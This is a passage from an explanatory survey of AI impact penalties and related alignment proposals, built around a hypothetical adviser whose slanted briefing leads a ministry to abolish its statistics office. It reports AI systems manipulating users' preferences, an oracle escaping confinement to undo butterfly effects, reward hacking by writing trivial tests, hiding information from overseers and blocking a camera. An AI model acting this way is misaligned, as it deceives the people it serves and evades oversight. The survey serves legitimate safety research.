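It is uncertain how likely this process is. Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms and incentives but do not measure the overall loss of influence, and they call for better ways to measure it. They also report that labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, so the large-scale replacement of workers their argument depends on was still a forecast when they wrote.

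*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption could fail, because building advanced AI takes working supply chains and political stability, which a society with decaying institutions may not be able to maintain. This objection is stronger against scenarios in which institutions collapse than against Kulveit and colleagues' milder one, in which the economy grows and public services improve while people have less and less say.

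Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming that people become economically unnecessary. He supposes that humans and their institutions still hold power, that no single actor dominates, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. Catastrophe could still come from harms such as disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks that make each other worse. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he sets aside ways AI might reduce the same harms. He notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far.

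In Bales's scenario, a false report might persuade voters to distrust the statistics office just when rising unemployment makes its figures most important. Neither the system that wrote the report nor the systems that replaced the workers would have to gain any power, so a penalty on power gains could be zero for all of them.

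## The view that long horizons penalise all influence

A penalty on power gains missed the slanted briefing because the adviser gained no power from it. Relative reachability with a look-ahead of 1,000 days would register the briefing's effect if designers could forecast the vote. But useful advice also changes what happens over 1,000 days, so critics argue that a penalty with such a long horizon would deter it too.

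### How small acts grow

Almost anything an agent does alters the timing of something else. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone lifting a finger. The movement eventually changes the weather, the weather delays a couple by a few seconds, and they conceive a different child, who changes the world in other ways. Running a computer also has such effects, because the computer gives off heat and people wait for its output.

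These differences spread quickly. Suppose that every day, each person affected slightly changes the day of one other person, chosen at random. In a country of 50 million, the change reaches everybody in about six weeks. By day 1,000, people have met, hired and married different people than they would have without the memo about office parking.

Nothing in a value-agnostic measure excludes any of this. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument in which an AI realises that it has tipped the Earth slightly off balance and that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. If impact means the amount of matter moved, killing everyone on Earth is trivial compared with that shift.

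The objection is that if every act has enormous long-run effects and the measure counts them all, then a β high enough to stop a harmful act also stops every useful one. Krakovna has accepted that, taken literally, this means no action is low-impact.

Large, unpredictable consequences of small acts are called butterfly effects, after the idea that a butterfly's wingbeat can change the weather far away. In an AXRP interview with Krakovna (2021), Daniel Filan pointed out that few people would call the butterfly's effect on the weather a side effect, whereas deliberately sending a hurricane into a major city surely is one. He asked what separates the two cases, other than that people care about one of them. Krakovna replied that a useful measure probably can't be wholly value-agnostic.

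### The oracle and the sneeze

Researchers had argued about this years earlier, in the comments on Armstrong's essay *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*. Armstrong imagined an AI that writes the program for a second AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. The penalty compares the AI's forecasts of the world with and without the program's arrival. It compares them on a huge number of measurements, such as each country's GDP and the volume of sewage pumped through each city, in order to ignore irrelevant detail.

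Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that such an AI would seek enormous power in order to cancel its own butterfly effects. In his example, someone asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whether a program ever stops. The oracle answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To return the world to its default course, the oracle escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

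Christiano replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes, and the AI has no idea that the sneeze will prevent a hurricane. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as depending on a million small events, so that changing any one of them changes whether it happens. In the simplest version, the hurricane forms if an odd number of the events occur. Let pᵢ be the AI's probability of being wrong about the i-th of the other events. Learning that the sneeze happened then changes its forecast of the hurricane by

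(1 − 2p₁) × (1 − 2p₂) × (1 − 2p₃) × …

If the AI is 99% sure of each event, the sneeze changes the forecast by 13 percentage points with 100 other events, but by only about two billionths with 1,000. With 1,000, the oracle therefore incurs almost no penalty, even though the sneeze may decide whether Florida survives.

Another commenter then proposed a case in which the oracle can foresee the consequences. The researchers have written the program so that it stops only if a certain theorem is true. The theorem leads to a discovery in physics, which leads to a new way of producing energy. Answering yes will predictably change the world, and refusing to answer may change it even more, because the researchers would learn from a refusal how much the answer matters. Yudkowsky agreed that he had this kind of case in mind.

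Christiano's version of the proposal avoids this problem by counting only the effects outside the box during the first hour. After thirty minutes, people destroy everything in the box except the answer, which they read only once the hour is over. This penalises the AI for breaking out but not for what people do with the answer. Christiano acknowledged that the AI could choose a malicious answer, and doubted that anyone could prevent this. Armstrong's essay also sets aside, by assumption, the long-term social impact of deploying such an AI. The penalty allows useful answers only because its horizon ends before anyone reads them, so it would also exempt the slanted briefing.

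### When unknown effects cancel

Christiano's first reply still works over a long horizon if designers average over possible futures before subtracting. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of 100 stretches of coast, and the adviser's memo changes which one, in a way nobody can predict. Each stretch has a 1% chance of being hit whether or not the adviser sends the memo, so the difference between the two forecasts is zero. But if designers compare one random future with the memo to one without it, the hurricane strikes different places 99% of the time, and the memo appears to have an enormous effect. Armstrong therefore specifies that the AI must estimate each probability before taking the difference.

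The order is easy to get wrong. Naiff and Goel believe that only predictable impact should count, yet one formula they offer as an example is

E[max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)|]

where each φᵢ is a feature of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price on the Shanghai stock exchange, s is the actual state and b the baseline. This takes the difference inside the average. If the closing price follows the same bell curve in both worlds and the two draws are independent, the average gap is about 1.13 standard deviations, although the agent has had no predictable effect on the price. With billions of features, the largest gap will be huge whatever the agent does. The 0.02 for the slanted briefing avoids this fault, because that calculation averages over the random outcomes in each world first.

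On AXRP, Krakovna described a drawback of averaging. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will walk in and eat the sushi. If they were going to come, the agent should leave the sushi for them, and if not, destroying it is a side effect. To tell these cases apart, the measure needs a specific alternative future, not an average over many. She has suggested using shared random numbers, but said it was unclear how this would carry over from a simulation to the real world. Using them would also bring butterfly effects back into the calculation, because a comparison between two specific futures counts every difference between them.

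Naiff and Goel note that unforeseeable consequences also trouble moral philosophers, who disagree about when people may ignore them. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), doubted that anyone is entitled to assume that an act's unknown good and bad effects cancel. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepted this assumption for cases like the different child, where there is no more reason to expect a saint from one act than from the other. She rejected it for cases where there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and nobody knows how to weigh them.

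The slanted briefing has effects of both kinds. It will change which children are conceived, and designers can reasonably leave that out. But it may also lead journalists to defend the statistics office, or lead other ministries to cut their own statisticians. Designers would be guessing if they assumed that these last two effects cancel out, because there are specific reasons to expect each.

The condition for effects to cancel out is also stricter in a value-agnostic measure than in moral philosophy, where a good effect can make up for an equally likely bad one. Under relative reachability, a gain in one state can't offset a loss in another, so an effect disappears from the penalty only if the chance of reaching each state is the same with and without the act.

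### Preserving options and ignoring detail

A second reply is that an agent can preserve options without preserving particular states. In a chaotic world, acting and doing nothing lead to futures that share no exact states. Relative reachability over exact states would then score lifting a finger almost as high as abolishing the statistics office, since either act makes every exact state in the do-nothing future unreachable.

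Whether a goal can be achieved need not depend on how futures diverge in this way. Krakovna gives the example of an auxiliary goal that rewards the presence of vases. Breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve in any possible future, however much those futures otherwise differ. Similarly, a country can have trustworthy official figures whichever children its citizens conceive. Turner compares rotating a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach with ruining the Earth but leaving one person enough to live on. A measure based on exact states gives the rotation the highest possible score, although ruining the Earth takes away far more of what that person could do.

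This reply depends on which goals the designers choose. Krakovna expected that goals drawn at random over detailed states would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner asked what would happen if the only auxiliary goal were for the agent to stay switched on, and Krakovna agreed that this would avoid the problem. But that goal would leave the statistics office unprotected, because abolishing the office doesn't make the adviser any more likely to be switched off.

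Designers can also leave irrelevant details out of the description of the world, as Krakovna proposed, but deciding what is irrelevant takes some knowledge of what people want. On AXRP she recalled Armstrong's example of an agent that may knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds losing ordinary water, but losing water that is special in some way could matter a great deal.

A coarse description can also hide harm. Filan describes a test case in which an AI has to cool a data centre. The normal way changes where hurricanes form but sends them to empty land. The AI could instead send the same number of hurricanes into industrial countries to stop those countries from emitting greenhouse gases. A description that includes only the number of hurricanes is the same for both plans. Armstrong warned that even with millions of measurements, an AI might take over the world while keeping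 all of them close to their expected values.

Together, these replies deal with most of the original objection. Designers who compare forecasts, choose auxiliary goals sensibly and leave out air molecules can ignore the different children and the redirected hurricanes, but not the vote on the statistics office, because the purpose of the long horizon is to prevent that harm. The remaining effects are those the adviser can foresee and people care about, and many come from persuasion and advice.

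### Two briefings with the same score

Suppose that on day 0 the adviser could instead send an accurate and balanced briefing in favour of a law that stops ministers from altering official figures before publication. The briefing would raise the chance that parliament passes the law on day 1,000 from 10% to 60%. The law would permanently put 4% of the counted states out of reach, namely those in which ministers still alter the figures. The expected penalty is

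0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02

The slanted briefing's penalty was also 0.02 (0.10 × 0.20). Both votes take place on day 1,000, so any window or discount factor changes the two penalties equally.

Changing β doesn't separate them either. Suppose the slanted briefing pleases the minister more and gives the adviser 0.30 units of reward, while the honest one gives 0.15.

| β | Penalty for either briefing, in units of reward | Slanted briefing (worth 0.30) | Honest briefing (worth 0.15) |
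|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | sends it | sends it |
| 10 | 0.20 | sends it | doesn't send it |
| 20 | 0.40 | doesn't send it | doesn't send it |

At a β of 10, the penalty stops only the honest briefing. Krakovna's method of starting with a high β and lowering it would also fail here, because the slanted briefing is the first one the adviser would send as β fell. If the minister preferred the honest briefing, some values of β would stop only the slanted one, but the task reward would then already favour the honest one.

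AUP may penalise the honest briefing even more, because it penalises gains as well as losses. If the law made another 4% of states reachable for the first time, a measure that counted changes in both directions would give the honest briefing a score of 0.04 and the slanted one 0.02.

The scores are equal because of the numbers chosen for the example, and a defender can reply that the worst acts score much higher than any briefing. An act certain to put 60% of states out of reach would score 0.60. With β at 5, the agent's penalty would be 3 units, compared with 0.10 for either briefing. A long horizon could therefore still help to prevent a catastrophe, but it can't reliably protect a single institution from bad advice, because good advice can change the future just as much.

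The researcher Wei Dai raised a similar doubt about AUP. He thinks that negative side effects in the real world are too complex for a simple measure to capture, and that AUP tries to avoid this problem by preventing only catastrophic ones. In his view, even if it succeeds, an AI that relies on AUP would not be safe to use for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better product or advancing someone's career. People would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of human extinction, where smaller side effects might be worth accepting. By that standard, a ministry should not rely on AUP to make its adviser safe.

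Many other useful tasks pose the same difficulty. Filan gave the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer, after which the patients live longer and do things they otherwise would not have done. Krakovna agreed that it is hard to list all the good consequences of completing a task, or to separate them from side effects. The penalty may even encourage deception. In another of Filan's test cases, an AI paints a car pink, and the owner will notice and tell people about it online. If the AI has to keep the world close to what it would have been without the paint job, it has a reason to trick the owner into thinking the car hasn't changed colour.

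### Using butterfly effects deliberately

Krakovna warned on AXRP that if unpredictable effects were exempt from the penalty, an agent might achieve its aims through butterfly effects. She also thought that penalising butterfly effects would produce strange incentives, and she knew of no good definition of a butterfly effect.

Whether an effect is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes in the weather that would redirect a simulated hurricane. Hurricane Fiona moved north towards Canada in 2022, and they wanted the simulated Fiona to turn west and strike the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. They adjusted the starting conditions 1,000 times, using a weather model that lets a computer calculate how each condition affects the forecast. After two simulated days, the storm had reached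 the target with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, against 976 in the unaltered forecast (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm). None of the 1,000 random changes of similar size that they also tried came close to producing the same result.

The random changes behave as Christiano assumes, since none of them could be expected to send the storm to a chosen place, but the changes found by the search do not. Still, the experiment falls well short of showing that an AI could steer hurricanes. The model was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, the altered conditions extended across a large region of the atmosphere, and Hakim and Agrawal give no probability for such a storm. The experiment also concerns physics rather than human choices, and nobody can yet calculate how a minister will respond to each word in a briefing.

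If the penalty uses the agent's own forecasts, it counts any butterfly effect the agent has predicted. Using a weaker model for the penalty than the agent uses for planning is dangerous. Krakovna has mentioned a weak model as one way to ignore butterfly effects, since people ignore them because their own models are weak. An adviser that understands the minister better than the penalty's model does could then choose a phrase it knows will lead to abolition, and the penalty's model would class the result as chance.

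Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, are more willing to exempt such effects. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for Charlie, whose vote will decide an election. Without the AI, he would eat apricots and vote for Alice, but if the AI serves him the biscuits he would prefer, he will vote for Bob. They argue that serving biscuits shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor events could swing such a close election. Filan was less sure, since an AI free to settle many closely balanced outcomes could have a great deal of influence over the world.

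Krakovna tentatively suggests addressing this danger by rewarding the agent for acting in ways that people can understand. If it served apricots to someone who had asked for biscuits, people would ask why. But an AI whose goal was for Bob to win could achieve it just by giving Charlie the breakfast he asked for, which nobody would question. An adviser could also influence an outcome without being questioned, by choosing which of several accurate briefings to send first.

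### Values, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI able to do useful things. He thinks that people who propose measures aim for the first two and usually say little about the third. To show how little the first two achieve alone, he pointed out that a penalty that always exceeded the agent's limit, so that the agent never acted, would satisfy nearly all the requirements Turner had set out for a good measure. Shah expected that if designers relaxed AUP enough to allow interesting plans, it would also allow catastrophic ones.

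He expected this but didn't prove it, and the SafeLife experiments give some reason to doubt it, at least for simple tasks. In those experiments, an agent with one auxiliary goal unrelated to human values did less damage and still completed its work. But the damage in SafeLife was never as useful as the task. In the ministry, harmful and helpful briefings both work by changing what officials decide, so the adviser can't avoid only the harmful influence without information about which decisions people want.

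Designers may need only a little information. In the example of the two briefings, suppose they multiply the loss of each state with trustworthy figures by three and leave the other states as they are. The slanted briefing then scores 0.06 and the honest one still scores 0.02, so any β between 5 and 7.5 stops the slanted briefing and allows the honest one. The designers only need to judge that a state lost through abolition matters more than twice as much as a state lost through the reform, which doesn't require a full account of human values.

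But somebody has to make that judgement for every institution the adviser might affect, and the penalty is then no longer value-agnostic. Filan has suggested that once designers have gathered this information, they might as well teach the AI what people value and do without an impact measure. Krakovna thinks a separate penalty could still be worthwhile if it is easier to specify than all of human values, and that it would make the AI's reward easier to inspect. For example, a minister could at least read a list of protected institutions and notice that the statistics office was missing.

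## The view that people's beliefs and power must be modelled directly

A list of protected institutions specifies what an adviser should leave alone, but not whether the adviser should be penalized when other people damage those institutions. In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), Turner found that either answer gives the agent a bad incentive. Other researchers have proposed modelling what people believe, want or can do, which may avoid the need to choose between them.

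### The clinginess dilemma

If the agent is penalised for a broken vase no matter who breaks it, it has a reason to interfere by keeping people away from vases, as it did with the sushi. Turner calls such an agent clingy. If the penalty leaves out what people do, the agent can threaten or persuade someone else into breaking the vase without penalty.

Turner worked out a way of comparing simulated futures that doesn't count people's own decisions as part of a machine's impact. If the machine moves a vase and a person then decides to break it, only the move counts against the machine. He conceded that this works only if the machine can't corrupt the person. He knew of no value-free way to distinguish a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something, after which someone decides to break a vase.

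He mentioned the Shapley value as a possible approach. This rule from game theory divides a joint result among participants according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose the extra ten percentage points of risk to the statistics office arise only if the adviser writes, the minister cuts the budget and parliament votes. The rule would assign a third of the harm to each, and the adviser's expected penalty would fall from 0.02 to about 0.007. If the same harm needed ten participants, the adviser's share would be 0.002, so an adviser could reduce its penalty by involving more people.

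One commenter on the essay doubted that the dilemma was so strict. The commenter argued that immobilising people is itself a large effect, so an agent that is penalised for people's reactions might simply avoid influencing them unduly. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without also giving the agent a strong reason to offset.

### When a misled public looks like no change

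An impact penalty can count what people do only if its model includes whatever leads them to act. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, point out that the usual reward functions depend on the state of the environment and not on anyone's beliefs. An impact penalty has the same gap if its designers leave beliefs out of the model.

Suppose the model represents the country only by its laws, budgets, staff and buildings. None of these has changed an hour after the minister reads the slanted briefing, so the rollouts with and without the briefing start from the same modelled state. The model therefore gives both the same chance of abolition, perhaps 5%, averaged over ministers of every opinion. The penalty is zero whether the look-ahead is 1,000 days or a century.

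A more detailed description would at least include the document in the minister's inbox, but it would also bring back the irrelevant detail that designers were supposed to leave out.

Some damage may never show up in budgets or buildings. If an adviser convinces the public that accurate unemployment figures are invented, the public loses the use of them, even though the statistics office still publishes them and every state with accurate figures stays reachable.

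### Penalising false beliefs

The most direct remedy is to put beliefs into the state and penalise false ones. Suppose the statistics office wastes 3% of its budget, and the slanted briefing raises the minister's estimate from 4% to 15%. His error has grown from 1 percentage point to 12 once he has read the briefing, so the designers need to look ahead a few hours instead of 1,000 days. The penalty also distinguishes the slanted briefing from the honest one that had the same score, because the honest one leaves the minister's beliefs accurate.

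Klassen and colleagues list this direct penalty as a problem for future research. The method they tested judges changes in belief by what they cost a person later. A robot acts first, and a person then acts in the same surroundings. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward proportional to

E[V(h, s)]

where s is the state it leaves behind, h is everything the person has observed, and V is how well the person can then expect to do. The formula needs both because the person chooses on the basis of what they have seen, while the actual state determines what happens next. A robot that moves the plates to another cupboard lowers V even if the new cupboard is closer, because the person will look in the old one first.

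They tested this in a small simulated kitchen where the person can't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work. They compared their robot with one that ignored the person and one that assumed the person could see everything.

| What happens in the kitchen | Person's loss, tested method | Loss if the robot ignores the person | Loss if the robot assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
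| Robot uses dishes and utensils; person wants the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The same, but the person wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | 0 | never finishes | 0 |
| Robot may knock over a "wet floor" sign | 0 | 10 (slips) | 10 (slips) |
| Robot may leave a cupboard of expired food open | 0 | 8 (eats it, falls ill) | 8 (eats it, falls ill) |

In the last row, the person comes to harm through the true belief that there is food in the cupboard. A penalty on false beliefs alone would miss this harm unless the designers also counted the mistaken belief that the food is fit to eat.

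The zeros are less impressive than they look because the researchers wrote the person's possible strategies by hand and gave the robot the correct value of each. They also weighted the person's losses about four times as heavily as the robot's own. In the first three rows, the robot gave up 4 points to put everything back where it had been, and it might not have done so with a lower weight.

In the adviser example, the tested method makes a long horizon necessary again. To measure how much a false belief about the statistics office harms a citizen, designers must work out how the citizen fares after the vote on day 1,000. They must also decide whose losses to count. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic setting contains many people whose aims may conflict, and in this example the minister may be happy with the result.

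A direct penalty avoids the long forecast but requires someone to decide which beliefs matter and what the truth is. It is possible to determine what share of its budget an office wastes, but harder to determine whether the office is "wasteful". The penalty would also miss an adviser that accurately tells the minister how to abolish the office with the least resistance.

### Comparing preferences with their natural course

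A briefing can also change what a minister wants without making him believe anything false. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in systems that choose which items to show a user. A recommender that plans for long-term engagement, meaning how much users enjoy or click on what they choose, can increase it by making their tastes easier to satisfy.

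The researchers first train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose, to simulate how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then compare those preferences with a "natural" course. Ideally, this would be how preferences develop in someone who can see and weigh all the available content. Nobody can observe such a person, so they substitute a user whose items come from a random recommender.

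The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores, which measure how engaging the chosen items are under the user's current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have had if shown random items. An item scores badly if the user would enjoy it only after the system had changed their preferences.

The test used simulated users over ten rounds of recommendations.

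| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Sum of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 |

The penalty raised the long-term recommender's sum from 6.33 to 16.05, which is unsurprising because the recommender was trained to increase that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase engagement, so the figures don't measure how often real recommenders manipulate people.

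The results with the learned model of users are more informative for slow harms, because designers of a real system would have only such a model. When the researchers trained an unpenalised long-term recommender on simulated users, the model estimated its sum at 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true sum was 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the recommender that changed users more was over double the true sum.

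In a version for the adviser, designers could compare the minister's opinion after the real briefing with his predicted opinion after briefings made of facts chosen at random from the ministry's file. Nobody would have to decide what a balanced briefing contains, but the result would still depend on the judgement of whoever compiled the file and decided what counts as one fact. Suppose the file holds 20 facts about the statistics office, of which 6 reflect badly on it. A random selection of five would contain 1.5 bad ones on average, whereas the slanted briefing contains five. The designers would need to forecast the minister's opinion over the next few days or weeks, but not the vote.

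This method also treats the natural course as safe. If the minister has a prejudice against statisticians that random facts wouldn't cure, the method counts a briefing that cures it as a departure from that course, just like a briefing that creates such a prejudice. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback, and regard the penalty as cautious because it flags any change that nobody has listed as safe.

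It is also unclear what the natural course would be without the adviser. Turner noted in the clinginess essay that if an AI did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another. A ministry with a silent adviser would soon buy a different one, and the new adviser's briefings would shape the minister's "natural" opinions.

### The agent's planning horizon

The agent's planning horizon, which determines how far ahead it seeks its own reward, is separate from the penalty's look-ahead window. A longer planning horizon can make it worthwhile for the agent to cause a harm that a longer look-ahead window could expose.

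Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse a case in which an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But that one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at plus 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. The researchers also prove a general version for a person who can have two sets of preferences and can't return to the first. If changing the person eventually gives the AI a higher average reward than it could get otherwise, its best plan over a long enough horizon is to change them.

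A short planning horizon removes some of an agent's incentives to influence people, because the agent can't carry out a plan with more steps than it considers and may not have time to make up for an initial loss. But a short horizon can also create such incentives. Misleading headlines get clicks today but make users distrust the service later, so only a system that plans ahead has a reason to avoid them. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

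They then compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. For instance, the AI could serve the preferences people have at each moment, those they started with, or those they would have had without the AI. Every option either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many cases the AI could do nothing. Serving the initial preferences can also lock them in. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences, the AI would keep him from changing his beliefs.

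The most cautious rule they propose allows a course of action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences that person might come to have. It would rule out the slanted briefing if the minister's preferences on day 0 included not being misled. It could also rule out an honest briefing that led him to drop a policy he supports. Only the minister's preferences count under this rule, not those of the citizens who lose their trustworthy figures. The researchers think designers could adapt the model to the combined preferences of a group, but leave that for later work.

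### Removing the incentive to work through people

Designers can try to make the adviser indifferent to a minister's opinions, so that they don't have to decide what those opinions ought to be. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to specify the right state and easy for a deliberate agent to do harm by changing it. Political beliefs are one of the paper's examples.

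The designers train the agent on the reward it would get if it took its chosen action but the delicate part of the environment developed as it would have after a default action. In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can shove them into the river. An ordinary agent shoves them. An agent trained with the new objective evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by shoving them and takes the long route.

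The agent doesn't try to keep the person on the path, which would be clingy. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

For the adviser, the designers would treat the minister's opinion of the statistics office as delicate. They would then calculate the reward for each briefing as if his opinion had developed the way it would have without that briefing. They wouldn't need to forecast the vote, because the calculation only concerns how the adviser gets its reward, but they would need a causal model of how his opinion affects that reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that for effects lasting more than one step, experiments alone can't establish the quantities involved, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

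An agent may cause a harm even when it has no incentive to do so. Suppose the slanted briefing earns the adviser 0.30 units of reward, with 0.10 from the minister's changed opinion and 0.20 from the minister's immediate enjoyment of a lively read. The new objective removes only the 0.10, leaving 0.20. If the honest briefing earns 0.15, all from how useful the minister immediately finds it, the adviser still prefers the slanted one. The chance of abolition therefore still rises from 2% to 12%, although the adviser now gains nothing by changing the minister's mind.

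Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that an agent is unlikely to damage it without trying to change it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear from many sides and can think for themselves. This applies less to a minister who relies on one adviser.

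Stability was absent in their second experiment, which used a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and removed the recommender's incentive to change them. This slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random changed preferences somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing people what they already liked.

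With this objective, designers don't have to specify which opinions a minister should hold, but they still have to choose which parts of the world are delicate. The researchers call this a complicated ethical decision. If designers protect only the minister's opinion, the adviser may still gain by influencing his deputy.

### Leaving foresight to a human approver

Another way to remove an incentive is to stop the agent from learning plans that pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent so that each action is worth only

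immediate reward + approval

where the approval comes from an overseer who estimates how useful the action will be in future. The agent gains nothing from what its action makes possible later, except through that estimate. The overseer must make the estimate without observing what the action led to.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by high-quality tests that neither model saw in training. In a second experiment, a language model could hide an applicant's nationality in its notes on a loan application, and in a third, a gridworld agent could block a camera. In all three, ordinary training produced the unwanted strategy and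 MONA didn't. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about plans that unfold over years.

MONA would remove the adviser's reason to send a briefing today that makes the minister easier to please next month, but it wouldn't stop the adviser from slanting a briefing to please him today. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method can't prevent flattery in individual replies, and that the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. If the minister gives the approval, a slanted briefing may get the highest rating.

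The adviser no longer has to plan as far as day 1,000, but whoever approves its briefings does. An official who checks each briefing before it goes out has to realise that this one could lead to abolition in three years. The researchers allow for more elaborate forms of approval, including prediction markets and whole research projects, which might do better than a busy official. But they also found in an experiment that approval that depends on outcomes can restore the incentive for multi-step plans. So if parliament does abolish the office, the designers can't feed that outcome back into the reward for the briefing. MONA therefore lacks the advantage that the initial inaction baseline had for slow harms.

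The method also brings in the approver's values, because the approver judges what is useful. Even if the approver is wise, the agent won't learn good strategies that the approver can't understand. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method in 2025 for the AI systems of that time, and presented it as something to study before AI becomes much more capable than people.

### Measuring people's power

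Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent could attain, and the same mathematics can also measure what people could attain. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) defined side effects by how they affect other agents' agency. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, makes human power the AI's whole objective.

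For each person, they consider many possible goals, each of which is some set of future states that the person might want to bring about. V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, allowing for habits, mistakes and what other people and the AI are likely to do. The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

with the sum taken over all the goals. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but they suggest 2.) Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results at 50% each, has none. Squaring therefore rewards the AI for making people's choices reliable. The AI never needs to know which goal a person actually has.

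Suppose a mayor could pursue any of four goals for her town. She succeeds 90% of the time with trustworthy statistics and 50% of the time without them. Before the briefing, the office has a 98% chance of surviving, so her chance of achieving each goal is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.892, and she has about 1.67 bits of power. After the briefing, her chance of achieving each goal falls to 0.852 and her power to about 1.54 bits.

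AUP missed this loss when it counted only the adviser's gains in power. Heitzig and Potham's measure also counts power that the minister gains at other people's expense. It combines people's scores so that inequality lowers the total. In the simplest version, the AI tries to keep the sum of 1/2^W over everyone low, where W is a person's score in bits. Two people with one bit each contribute 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while one person with two bits and another with none contribute 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Moving official statistics into the minister's office would therefore count as a loss if it shifted power to him in this way.

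The measure also rewards the adviser for making binding commitments. To predict what people will do, Heitzig and Potham assume that people expect the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out. An adviser that committed itself to handing over the full file on request would therefore be safer for people to rely on, and could increase their power without guessing what they want.

None of this shortens the horizon by much. The mayor's loss of 0.13 bits depends on the same forecast of 2% and 12% that relative reachability needed. Designers would also have to predict how well she governs with and without the figures. If a misled official immediately becomes worse at pursuing her goals, the measure might register part of the harm sooner, but only if the model of her decisions is good enough to show it.

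The result also depends heavily on which goals the designers include. If the only goals were "the office exists" and "the office doesn't exist", a citizen who could influence neither would have slightly less than zero bits before the briefing and exactly zero once abolition was certain. The measure would rate this certainty as an improvement because it makes the future more predictable. The loss appears only when designers include goals that people need statistics to achieve.

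Heitzig and Potham support the proposal with algorithms and an analysis of typical situations, and call their assessment cautious. They have the AI maximise human power only softly, so that it doesn't pursue the highest score regardless of the consequences.

Even so, the agent could become clingy again. Its reward depends on how much power people have, no matter who increases or reduces that power, so it might have a reason to obstruct a vote to abolish the office even if it had never sent a briefing. But obstruction would also lower its reward by reducing the power of members of parliament to decide. Whether the agent would leave parliament alone depends on how the designers weigh the members' freedom to abolish the office against what everyone else could do with the office's figures.

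## How long AI influence on people lasts and whether it accumulates

Several of the proposals above would have designers measure something within days, such as a minister's false belief or changed opinion, instead of forecasting the vote. They work only if a harm that arrives years later leaves a measurable trace soon after the act. Persuasion experiments offer some evidence about this, because researchers have recorded what AI systems write, how far people's opinions move, and how much of that change remains weeks or months later.

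### Manipulative wording as an early sign

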